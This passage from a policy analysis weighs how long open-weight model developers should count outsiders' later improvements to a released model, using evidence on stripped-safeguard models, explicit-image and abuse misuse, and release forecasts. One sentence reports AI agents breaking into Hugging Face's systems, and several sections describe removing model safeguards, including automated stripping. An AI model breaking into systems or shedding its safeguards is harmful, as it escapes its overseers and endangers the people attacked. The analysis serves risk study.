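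But the case also partly supports the supersession argument. In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, apparently after returning to training on explicit images, and many people adopted it to make such images. They were willing to switch once a newer model did what they wanted. The 1.x models still have about twice as many derivatives as SDXL, but those derivatives have had almost a year longer to accumulate, and people may no longer use some of them.

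Not every explicit image is abusive, so these counts are an indirect measure of harm. Kamachee and colleagues cite several studies which found that the 1.x models became the main ones people used to make sexual images of others without their consent. They also cite a 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the collection of web images that Stability AI had used to train the 1.x models. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), LAION later updated the collection to deal with the problem. The update did not change the models that Stability AI had already trained on the earlier version.

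The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has observed that open models are offenders' "tool of choice" for making such images. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* quotes the charity's explanation that offenders can run these models offline on their own devices, with little chance of detection. This explains why offenders prefer open models to closed ones, but not why they would prefer an old open model to a new one.

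The host of version 1.5 removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but many people downloaded a copy from a new page. That copy gave anyone planning abuse another way to get the model, though most people probably downloaded it for lawful uses.

More recent evidence on video shows people adopting newer models. In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched online communities for ten popular open video generators. They used explicit content in general as a stand-in for abuse, which they could not count directly. Alibaba's Wan 2.x, first released that year, accounted for 62% of the explicit video models they found on the sharing site and an archive of it. On explicit discussion forums, Stable Video Diffusion, a 2023 model, accounted for 46% of the search results and Wan for 40%. Old posts still appear in searches, so the forum figures favour the older model.

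Offenders also seem to adopt newer models quickly. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported finding more than 260 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so offenders who wanted video had to use something newer. Abusers can also use closed models if the controls are weak. Kamachee and colleagues note that users of xAI's Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour during a wave of misuse that began in late December 2025.

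### Which language models people strip

People who remove safeguards from language models mostly work on popular model families, and they adopt new releases quickly. Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face by September 2025. About half (4,386) came from the Llama family, 1,096 from the Qwen2 generation and 429 from Qwen3. Qwen3 had been out for less than five months, so people were making roughly 100 modified versions of it a month. The total also grew faster after major new releases and more slowly when there were fewer.

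The Llama figure may be too high. Sokhansanj sorted models partly by architecture, and other developers have used Llama's architecture in their own models. One of the search terms was "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may never have had their safeguards removed. The figure also combines Llama models from several years, and it doesn't indicate how many had already been surpassed when somebody modified them.

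Changes over time are more informative than totals. Among stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found that the share of new ones built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these were built on Qwen. The people who strip models therefore changed their preferred bases in little more than a year, much as ordinary fine-tuners did. 10a Labs thinks they chose Qwen mainly because it was widely used. It used an AI model to classify what it found and did not have people check the results, so small differences in its figures mean little.

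Lin and colleagues' survey of "uncensored" models is weaker evidence for the persistence argument than it first appears. They identified 11,598 such models by early 2025, and the most downloaded were old. Mistral 7B, from September 2023, had almost 20 million downloads, and the even older GPT-Neo and GPT-J were also in the top ten. But these three are ordinary base models whose developers never trained them to refuse harmful requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most people who downloaded them probably had harmless reasons. The download totals also build up over years and include automatic requests. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies of other models, so there were far fewer distinct models.

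Automation may reduce old models' advantage in ready-made derivatives. Before November 2025, stripping a model of its safeguards usually took some technical knowledge. Then a new program automated the work. According to 10a Labs, the number of new stripped models, not counting repackaged copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338. If volunteers can strip each new model soon after its release, an unskilled attacker has less reason to stay with an old one. Automated stripping doesn't replace training a derivative for a specific harmful task, which still requires suitable data.

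### Criminal uses that name a model

Reports of real misuse rarely identify the base model. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, citing the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. The report doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell whether the person chose an older one.

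WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals sold on underground forums, is a clearer case. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it used GPT-J, as did a similar service called EscapeGPT. GPT-J was released in 2021, and Meta's first Llama models had surpassed it by the time WormGPT appeared in 2023. The seller apparently thought that a surpassed model with no refusals was good enough to charge for, though this is little evidence of how useful it was to the buyers.

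Another case involves Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. 10a Labs found a hacking assistant and a malware generator that one person had built on a Dolphin derivative of Mixtral. Many newer models had surpassed Mixtral by the time 10a Labs finished its count in March 2026, but the tools' maker may have chosen it before then. The tools were ordinary software around an existing model, and the maker had added the malicious part through instructions and an interface. Moving them to a newer model would probably not have taken much work.

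10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications as malicious by design, which shows what their makers intended but not whether anyone used them to commit a crime.

State-linked hacking groups have less reason than a lone criminal to stay with an older model, because they can usually afford the hardware and expertise that a newer one requires. The public evidence on these groups mostly concerns models other than older open ones. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies have found state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations, but that evidence leaves out groups that run open models on their own computers.

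### If newer models resist harmful training

Most safety training leaves the dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and researchers have had little success making that training harder to undo. Casper says the best methods usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. A step is one update to the weights, and even a small fine-tuning run can include hundreds.

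*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a different defence, keeping the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford removed text related to biological hazards from the training data, then tested how well the resulting models resisted fine-tuning meant to make them harmful. Casper, who worked on the study, says that filtering improved resistance about tenfold over earlier defences added after the original training. Casper and colleagues report that the multi-stage filtering needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

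Casper calls the study a proof of concept. The filter discarded many harmless documents, and it isn't clear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They also question how well it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

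Even a resistant model can become dangerous. Casper and colleagues say enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. An attacker might also supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model, by giving it documents or a web browser.

So far, developers' attempts at filtering have had mixed results. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, but Casper and colleagues say that OpenAI's tests showed the filter was ineffective. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from Wan's training data, yet Wan became one of the most popular models for explicit video. Stable Diffusion 2's filter is the main public example of one that coincided with a large drop in unwanted use, but Stability AI apparently abandoned it in its next major model.

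If developers learn to filter training data well, old unfiltered models will become more attractive to attackers. Suppose an old model scores 50 on a test of dangerous biology knowledge and people improve it by 5 points a year, while every newer open model scores 30 because its developer filtered the training data. An attacker who can't retrain the newer models gains 20 points by choosing the old one at first, and 25 points a year later. This would be true even if the old model were far behind in mathematics and programming.

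Safer new models would therefore make an old model's growth matter for longer, but only while all the capable new open models were filtered. If a single developer released an equally capable model without a filter, attackers would have a replacement, much as SDXL gave one to people who had rejected Stable Diffusion 2.

### Harms that need the newest model

People who make the supersession argument can reply that the misuse cases so far involve tasks that don't need a very capable model. Someone can make an abusive image with a 2022 model, and GPT-J was apparently good enough for criminals to sell. The counts also reflect the models available when people built these tools. We can't infer from them which model an attacker would choose for a task that no old model can do.

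An old model that runs on a cheap PC and never refuses is no help in breaking into a well-defended network if it can't find a way in. An attacker would then gain more by renting a server and running the newest open model.

Advanced hacking is the clearest example, partly because defenders fix known security holes and can use new models to find others, so an attack that works this year may fail next year. An old model has to improve just to remain as useful to an attacker as it was at release. People can still use old models for simple malware and for attacks on systems that nobody updates, but a newer model of the same size would usually work at least as well for both.

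Older models more often have an advantage for making sexual images of real people. Victims have no defence that improves with each new model, and a picture that was convincing enough to cause harm in 2023 is still convincing enough today. Old image models also run on ordinary computers, and people have made thousands of derivatives of them for this purpose. If newer image models come with filters that work, the old ones will keep attracting abusers for a long time. However, abusers have already moved to newer models for new kinds of output, such as realistic video.

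A model's age probably makes little difference to someone who wants text for simple scams or harassment. Old models are good enough, and newer ones are just as easy to strip of safeguards and run. An old model's growth adds little here because people can already get the same help from many other models.

For now, someone planning a biological attack would probably gain most from the newest models, since even those have only recently come close to expert performance on some tests of practical laboratory knowledge. But making a pathogen doesn't become harder as AI improves, unless governments and companies strengthen other barriers, such as screening of DNA orders. An old model that eventually became good enough to help would therefore stay good enough. Filtering has also worked better in biology than in other fields, so future open models could be less useful for making a pathogen than an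 unfiltered one that people already have.

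## Can a developer count on others to release newer models?

A developer can be fairly confident that other companies will keep publishing better small models, but much less confident about the largest and most capable ones. In November 2026 Alibaba kept its new flagship model closed, and Moonshot and Tencent weakened the hacking abilities of theirs. Predictions of further releases are also least reliable when they matter most, because developers are most likely to stop publishing once their models become dangerous.

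Correctly predicting that others will release newer models doesn't settle what a developer should do. If every company excuses its release by pointing to the others, together they can make a dangerous capability public even though no single release seemed to add much.

### Why the largest releases could slow down

Meta's Llama models were the most common starting point for fine-tunes in 2024, but Meta kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026. In August it went back to publishing weights with Muse Glimmer, a model less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1-405B. Singh, in *Knowledge Nugget*, describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model with a permissive licence that runs on a PC with one consumer graphics card.

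Alibaba made a similar change in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the 2.4-trillion-parameter model has no public weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised to publish smaller versions, and by 4 December it had published the weights of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Alibaba's decision not to release Qwen4-Max's weights probably let a rival keep its lead among open models for longer. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published only 12 days before, on coding tests. If Alibaba had released the weights and the claim held for other abilities, K3.1 Pro would have lost its lead among open models in under two weeks. Instead, it still led in early December.

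Developers can also release a model with the abilities that worry them removed. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro. Such a model can be the best open model overall without replacing an older one for attackers. If K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than the older GLM-5.3, an attacker would keep using GLM-5.3, and improvements to GLM-5.3's hacking skills would still add risk.

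Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, which slowed it but did not stop it. Before publishing the weights, Z.ai had security partners test the model because of dual-use risks (the same abilities help both defenders and attackers), and it warned organisations about security holes in their systems. Anyone forecasting the next open release now has to allow for a similar review, and for the chance that the reviewers advise against publishing.

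Other obstacles could slow Chinese developers even if they want to publish everything. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. American companies have also made it harder to distil their models. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, so the effect of these restrictions is hard to predict.

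### Why releases could continue anyway

Since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, observers have speculated that the Chinese government would force companies to close their models, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that "the open releases have kept coming".

The supply of open models also doesn't depend on any single developer. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. Each comes from a different company, and a fifth company, Xiaomi, makes the popular MiMo models. But all five companies are Chinese, so one decision by the Chinese government or one American chip rule could affect them all at once.

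Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense for a company that can't serve all its customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that giving away the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could. Moonshot would have less reason to do this if it got more chips, or if the companies hosting K3 took customers who would have paid Moonshot.

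Some American companies have a different motive. Amazon sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit when people run free models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reported in December that Amazon had presented its first open-weight model and that Nvidia planned to add to its Nemotron family. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had raised doubts in November about the company's commitment to open models, but the plan suggests it hasn't changed course so far. An analyst quoted by UA.News is unsure whether open models will bring in lasting revenue.

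Even with more publishers, newer models may not overtake older ones any faster. Amazon's model appears to be Ergo, which was much further behind the best closed models at its release than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Mistral, which briefly led the open models in 2024, published Shieldstral in the summer of 2026, a small model that checks text and images against written rules. It's useful for building safeguards but can't replace a chat model.

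A developer of a model that fits on one graphics card can therefore expect Meta, Alibaba and others to release competing models. Fewer companies could produce a successor to a model that would lead the open models, and some of them now have reasons not to release one.

### Laws and company policies

Few rules directly limit the publication of weights. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models didn't cover open ones in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

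The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act makes a large open release more expensive in Europe but doesn't prohibit it.

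China's position is the most important for the forecast and the least settled. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, then for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit deployment abroad of language models judged "world-leading". If the final rules treat a public download as an export, they would block the models most likely to become the best open ones and leave weaker ones available.

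DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December. It covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Staff assign each model a separate tier for each of these. The company's "red lines" mark the risks it considers unacceptable. The table combines the accounts in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and 程's Chinese-language article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

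| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with the strongest open model or above it, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines, tests without safeguards, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
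| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or above them | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and the policy doesn't rule out publishing even an L3 model. But the extra requirements start when a model would match or overtake the best open one, and the supersession argument depends on those releases. If every developer adopted this policy and seldom approved L2 or L3 models, new releases would rarely overtake the best open model, however many weaker models companies published.

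### If developers stop because models have become dangerous

The median lead of about two months comes from a period when developers thought their next models were safe enough to publish, so it is a poor guide to what they will do when their models are near the danger threshold.

Suppose several companies find in testing that their next models would give novices serious help with biological weapons, and they all keep the weights private. The best open models are just below that level of capability. No better open model arrives, but people keep improving the existing ones, and a small gain is enough to make one of them dangerous. Distillation from the closed models may speed this up.

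A developer who planned only for the typical case would have left too small a margin. For example, suppose it sees a 90% chance that rivals keep publishing and one overtakes its model in 3 months, and a 10% chance that they all stop for five years. The expected time without a better open model is

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 60 = 8.7 \text{ months}$$

The unlikely case accounts for 6 of the 8.7 months. It accounts for an even larger share of the danger, because the model is already close to the threshold during those months.

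Developers are unlikely to all stop releasing newer models at the same moment. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model because they differ in how much risk they accept, and one company that disagrees with the rest is enough to overtake the old model. But that company would have published a model above the threshold, so the old model's growth would add little only because something more dangerous was available.

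Companies could also stop publishing large models but keep publishing small ones, as Meta and Alibaba have partly done. The developer of a small model could then keep relying on newer small models until those approached the threshold too. The developer of the last large open model would have to count that model's growth for as long as the pause lasted.

### How small increases add up

Even if others do keep publishing, as forecast, a developer who compares each new model only with the previous release can still help raise the total risk a great deal. Suppose ten companies publish one model each. The best open model scores 90 at the start, each new model scores 2 points more than the last, and the danger threshold is 105.

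| Release | Score | Added to the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 104 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 106 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 110 | 2 | 20 |

If each company accepts an increase of up to 3 points, all ten publish. The eighth model crosses the threshold, though its developer can truthfully say it is only 2 points better than the seventh. The measurements are correct, since the ten contributions add up to exactly 20. The companies' mistake was to limit each increase without limiting the total.

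Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation in the *International AI Safety Report*. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning in their November framework and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. In the example, a review would help only if the reviewers compared the new model with the start of the series or with the danger threshold.

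Judging open models by how far they trail closed ones creates a similar problem. If open models always stay 8 points behind, they improve as fast as the closed ones and will eventually pass any fixed threshold, even though the constant gap makes them look safe. Tse and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the risk of an unrestricted release be acceptable in itself.

DeepSeek's policy partly protects against the problem by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. But the boundary between L1 and L2 moves up whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model. If another company released a model that exceeded DeepSeek's red lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall in L1 and would not have to meet the extra requirements for L2, so only the ordinary safety assessment could stop its release.

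One company's release can change what another is willing to publish, so a developer that treats others' releases as fixed overlooks its own influence on them.

Comparing every new model with a fixed starting point doesn't account for better defences, such as screening of DNA orders, which can justify a higher danger threshold. A rival's release is not a reason to raise the threshold, because it doesn't improve those defences.

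The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. When all of them have pressed, the victims are in agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer has acted wrongly, because each knows what they are doing together. His case shows that a small contribution is not a sufficient excuse, but it doesn't show that all ten companies should have withheld their models, because each model also has harmless uses, while the torturers do no good.

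### Two developers with the same excuse

In the ten-step example, every release adds something. But if two companies publish equally dangerous models at the same time, each can claim to have added nothing, because the other's release would have been enough to cause the same outcome. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. The man would still have died if one of them had not fired, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference.

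This needs a limit, or anyone who joined in could be blamed, however irrelevant their act. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two companies publish models above the threshold and a third publishes a much weaker one, the group consists of the first two, because the harm would have been the same whether or not the third published its model.

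Two AI companies will rarely publish models at the same moment, and more often one will predict that the other will publish soon. Suppose companies A and B each release a dangerous model because they expect the other to. Both predictions come true, but perhaps only because each company acted on its prediction. If each had expected the other to hold back, they might not have released either model.

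The excuse is stronger when B has already published its model, because A can't undo that release and A's managers don't have to guess what B will do. They still have to check that B's model gives the same people the same dangerous help, and that A's model won't become a better base for harmful fine-tunes.

### "Others will publish anyway"

The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves nothing if others publish, and gives up the good that the model would have done. Parfit also gives an example that supports this reply. Four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and five are available. If you are one of the first four, you can leave to save ten other people on your own, because the fifth person will take your place. Parfit thinks you should leave, because those ten people would die if you stayed to claim a share of the credit for saving the miners.

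So it can be right to take other people's actions into account, and even to rely on them, but the fifth rescuer has to be there and be strong enough to replace you.

A simple calculation shows how sure a developer would need to be. Let $h$ be the harm if a dangerous model becomes openly available, $b$ the benefit that only this developer's release would bring, and $p$ the probability that someone else makes an equally dangerous model available at about the same time. The release adds harm only if nobody else publishes, so it does more good than harm on average if

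$$b > (1-p)\,h \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > 1-\frac{b}{h}$$

If the harm is 10 times the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure that someone else will publish. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 99% sure.

A developer with many competitors can more easily be confident that someone else will release a newer model. If ten other developers are each 80% likely to hold back and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 89%. But they may run similar tests, see the same danger and face the same government, and so all hold back. Public commitments can also affect what other developers decide. A company that announces it won't publish models beyond some level of capability gives its rivals less reason to expect a release and weakens their excuse for going first.

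The formula also leaves out delay. If a rival will publish in six months, a company that withholds its model may give defenders six months to repair their systems. Z.ai used the time before GLM-5.3's release this way. The delay is worth less if nobody can reduce the danger in that time.

A developer can't assume that rivals' models will make its own model's harms redundant but not its benefits, unless its model offers something that theirs don't, such as better support for a neglected language. For example, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. If another company had published an equally good open model, Hugging Face could have used that instead.

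Hedlin argues that the models others release could lack safety. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the field to China. Publishing a safer model may do good even when other companies publish theirs anyway. Businesses could adopt it instead of a riskier one, though people planning harm would have no reason to switch.

The reply is most convincing for an ordinary small model that already has close substitutes, with more arriving every few months. It is least convincing for a model that would be the first above the danger threshold. Few companies could match such a model soon, and those few might be holding back because of the same danger. The harm could also be many times larger than the benefit.

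## How long a horizon should a safety margin cover?

The right horizon depends on whom the developer is worried about. Ideally, the margin would cover a model's growth until those people could get equally dangerous help from another model. A well-funded group may reach that point within months of the release. A novice with one graphics card may take years, or never reach it if other developers stop publishing.

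Regulators would find that standard hard to check, so a simpler rule has some appeal. A developer could count a model's growth for a fixed period, until a newer open model surpasses it, for as long as many people use it, or for its whole life.

### Four rules, one model

In the invented example, model A scores 100 at release and gains 6 points in its first year. Suppose it gains 3 more in its second year and the yearly gain keeps halving after that. After $n$ full years, people have added

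$$G(n) = 12\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{n}}\right)$$

points, a total that approaches 12 but never passes it. A newer model overtakes A after 4.5 months, when A has gained 2.25 points. Suppose also that people use A heavily for two years.

| Rule | Horizon for A | Gain counted | Score counted | Publish if the threshold is 105? | Publish if the threshold is 110? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until surpassed | 4.5 months | 2.25 | 102.25 | Yes | Yes |
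| Fixed period | 1 year | 6 | 106 | No | Yes |
| While heavily used | 2 years | 9 | 109 | No | Yes |
| Whole life | No end | 12 | 112 | No | No |

With a danger threshold of 105, the developer publishes A only if it stops counting A's growth when a newer model overtakes A. With a threshold of 110, it would also publish A if it counted one year of growth or the growth over two years of heavy use. If it expected three years of heavy use, it would count 10.5 points of growth and withhold A. If it counted growth over A's whole life, it would withhold A at either threshold.

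### A fixed period

Regulators and auditors would probably favour a fixed period because they can check it. Every developer would use the same number of months and would have to forecast only how much outsiders will add to the model in that time.

The weakness is that the horizon's length doesn't depend on the model or its rivals. With a threshold of 110, a developer using a one-year horizon publishes A, which crosses the threshold two years and eight months after release. If rivals have kept improving by 14 points a year, the best of them scores about 134 by then, and A adds nothing for anyone who can run that rival. If rivals have stopped publishing, A could be the first open model above the threshold. The developer would have published A in either case.

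A one-year horizon would have worked fairly well for Stable Diffusion 1.x, because SDXL gave people who made explicit images a replacement after eleven months. But that was luck, since nobody could have known in August 2022 that version 2 would fail to replace the 1.x models or that SDXL would succeed.

### Until a newer model surpasses it

Under the supersession argument, a safety margin needs to cover a model's growth only until a newer open model surpasses it. To set that horizon, a developer has to forecast when a rival will outperform its model, including any improvements people have made to the developer's model by then. The developer needs a separate forecast for each dangerous field, and should count only rivals that the people it worries about could run and strip of safeguards.

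The average wait for a better model is a poor guide to how long a safety margin should cover. In the earlier example of a 90% chance of a better model in 3 months and a 10% chance of none for five years, A gains 4.35 points over the average wait, so a developer who relied on that average and had a threshold of 105 would publish. But in the unlikely case, A crosses the threshold at month 10 and no better model arrives for another four years. To cover that case, the developer has to count five years of growth, or 11.6 points, almost as much as A ever gains.

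The rule also works differently if everyone follows it. Suppose all developers share a fixed threshold of 110 and every model gains 12 points over its life, as A does. No newer model ever surpasses the release with the highest starting score, so its developer has to count all 12 points and can publish only if the model starts below 98. All other releases start lower still, so nobody could publish A, which starts at 100.

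In that world, developers who count a model's growth only until it is surpassed can publish no more than developers who count growth over its whole life. They can publish more only if better defences raise the threshold over time, or if another developer publishes a model they would consider too dangerous to release themselves. The second condition is realistic, but a developer who relies on it needs someone else to take the risk first.

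### While people still use it

A horizon based on use would suit people who accept the persistence argument but don't want to count growth that almost nobody will benefit from. The developer would have to forecast how long people will use the model and decide how much use counts as substantial.

How the developer measures use can change the result a lot. Meta's models dropped out of the ten busiest on OpenRouter about 13 months after Llama 3.1 was released. People were still making many new Llama derivatives after a year and a half, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still in heavy demand after nearly three years. If A followed these patterns, the developer would count 6.25, 7.5 or about 10.5 points, respectively. With a threshold of 107, it would publish A only if it measured use by traffic through hosting companies.

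The rule can also fail by counting the wrong people. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 still gets hundreds of millions of downloads a month, so its horizon would extend indefinitely, though its growth poses no serious danger. A chat model's horizon could end too soon if businesses abandoned the model while a few misusers kept it. And if someone publishes a much better derivative after the horizon has ended, people may return to a model whose use the developer has stopped counting.

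### The whole life

People who worry most about catastrophic harm would count all of a model's later growth, especially for biological attacks, which don't become harder as AI improves. They don't have to forecast what rivals or users will do, but they need to know how much the model can gain in total, which nobody can estimate well.

A's total stays below 12 points only because its yearly gains halve. Suppose they were 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 points instead, so that the gain in year $n$ is $6/n$. The two versions of A are identical for the first two years, so a developer with two years of records couldn't tell which it had. After three years they are only half a point apart. After five years the second version has gained 13.7 points, and its total keeps rising without limit, so no margin would be large enough.

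The ceilings that Zhang and colleagues estimated are some reason to expect fine-tuning gains to level off for many skills, though not for mathematics.

Counting a model's whole life also has a drawback. With a threshold of 110, the developer withholds A because of growth that becomes dangerous only in its third year. By then, almost everyone who could misuse A may have a better model, and researchers and small firms will have gone without A without any gain in safety.

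### Weighing misuse against the alternatives

All four rules treat growth as fully relevant until a certain date and irrelevant afterwards. A developer could instead weight each year's growth by how much harm it makes possible:

$$\text{added risk} = \sum_t U(t)\,D(t)$$

$U(t)$ is the number of people using the model in year $t$ who intend serious harm and could carry it out with enough help. $D(t)$ is how much the model adds beyond the best alternative those people can get, run and adapt. The developer would calculate a separate sum for each group of people and each dangerous field, and give more weight to groups that could do more damage.

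The supersession argument is that $D$ soon falls to zero and stays there, so the size of $U$ doesn't matter. The persistence argument is that $D$ stays above zero for some people while $U$ is still substantial. Download counts are weak evidence about $U$, since most users are harmless, and they aren't evidence about $D$. Leaderboards are evidence about $D$, but only for people who can run the leading models.

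In one hypothetical case, novices have one graphics card each, and newer small models improve slowly in a dangerous field because their developers filter the training data. When A comes out, the best other model these novices can run scores 94, and the top score among the other models they can run rises by 6 points a year. All the numbers are invented, and the scores are for the middle of each year.

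| Year | Novices using A | A's score | Best alternative | A adds | People × points | People × points if nobody improves A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 103 | 97 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 107.5 | 103 | 4.5 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 109.75 | 109 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 110.9 | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the total of 99, 30 would have existed even if A had never improved, and A's growth accounts for the other 69. A one-year horizon would cover 30 of those 69 and a two-year horizon would cover 66, so two years is about right for this group. That is much longer than the 4.5 months it took a newer model to gain the general lead.

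The result depends heavily on how fast the alternatives improve. If small models improved by 14 points a year, as the best open models do in the example, A would lose its lead after nine months among the models these novices can run. That is closer to the earlier rough estimate of six months to a year for small models in general. The longer horizon applies to fields where newer models lack the dangerous skill.

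A well-funded group can rent servers and adapt the newest model, so A's growth never adds more than 1.3 points to what the group can get. Commey's assumed rates differ similarly between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers. But if new releases stopped, the well-funded group would be best able to improve A itself.

The two groups also affect each other. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four levels: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI developer. A professional team may gain little from its own derivative of A, because it could have used a newer model. But if the team publishes that derivative, A's score rises for every novice who downloads it.

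Multiplying the number of people by points is too simple when a task needs only a certain level of help. Suppose the task requires a score of 105. A reaches it at month 10 and the novices' best alternative reaches it at month 22, so A's growth gives them the help they need a year earlier. The well-funded group has a rival model that scores above 105 before month 7, so it doesn't need A's growth for this task.

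Nobody can measure $U$ for serious attacks, so the formula won't produce a reliable total. It is more useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing the attackers before running evaluations, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. A developer that did this couldn't see its test results and then choose the attackers that justified the shortest horizon.

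### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Code of Practice requires a margin for later improvement but doesn't specify how many months it should cover. The Code is voluntary, though the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dates from 10 July 2025 and covers models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are open.

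It says the safety margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for several uncertainties, including the chance of "capability improvements after the time of assessment", that the tests may have missed some of the model's ability, and that people may get around the safeguards. The margin therefore has to be larger than the forecast growth. If tests might understate A's score by 3 points, a developer using a one-year horizon needs a margin of more than 9 points instead of 6.

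The Code requires developers to describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, and to consider in the yearly review of their own safety rules how people will use their models over the next twelve months. Neither period is a horizon for the safety margin, and both are much shorter than the time for which people can use published weights.

Developers must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their case for release would no longer hold. A developer relying on the supersession argument could write that its case fails if no better open model appears within six months. Regulators could then see the assumption, but the weights would already be public by the time the condition came true.

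Some other parts of the Code do follow the supersession argument. For example, developers don't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for general abilities, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the exemption compares single versions of each model, so it leaves out what people could later add to the weaker one. It also has no separate test for each dangerous field.

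The AI Act also defines systemic risk by comparison with other models, as risk specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they expected only about 5 to 15 developers to fall under these duties. They want the Commission to apply them only to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission did, an old release could drop out of the category because newer models had improved, even if outsiders had made the old one more dangerous since its release.

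### Developers' own frameworks

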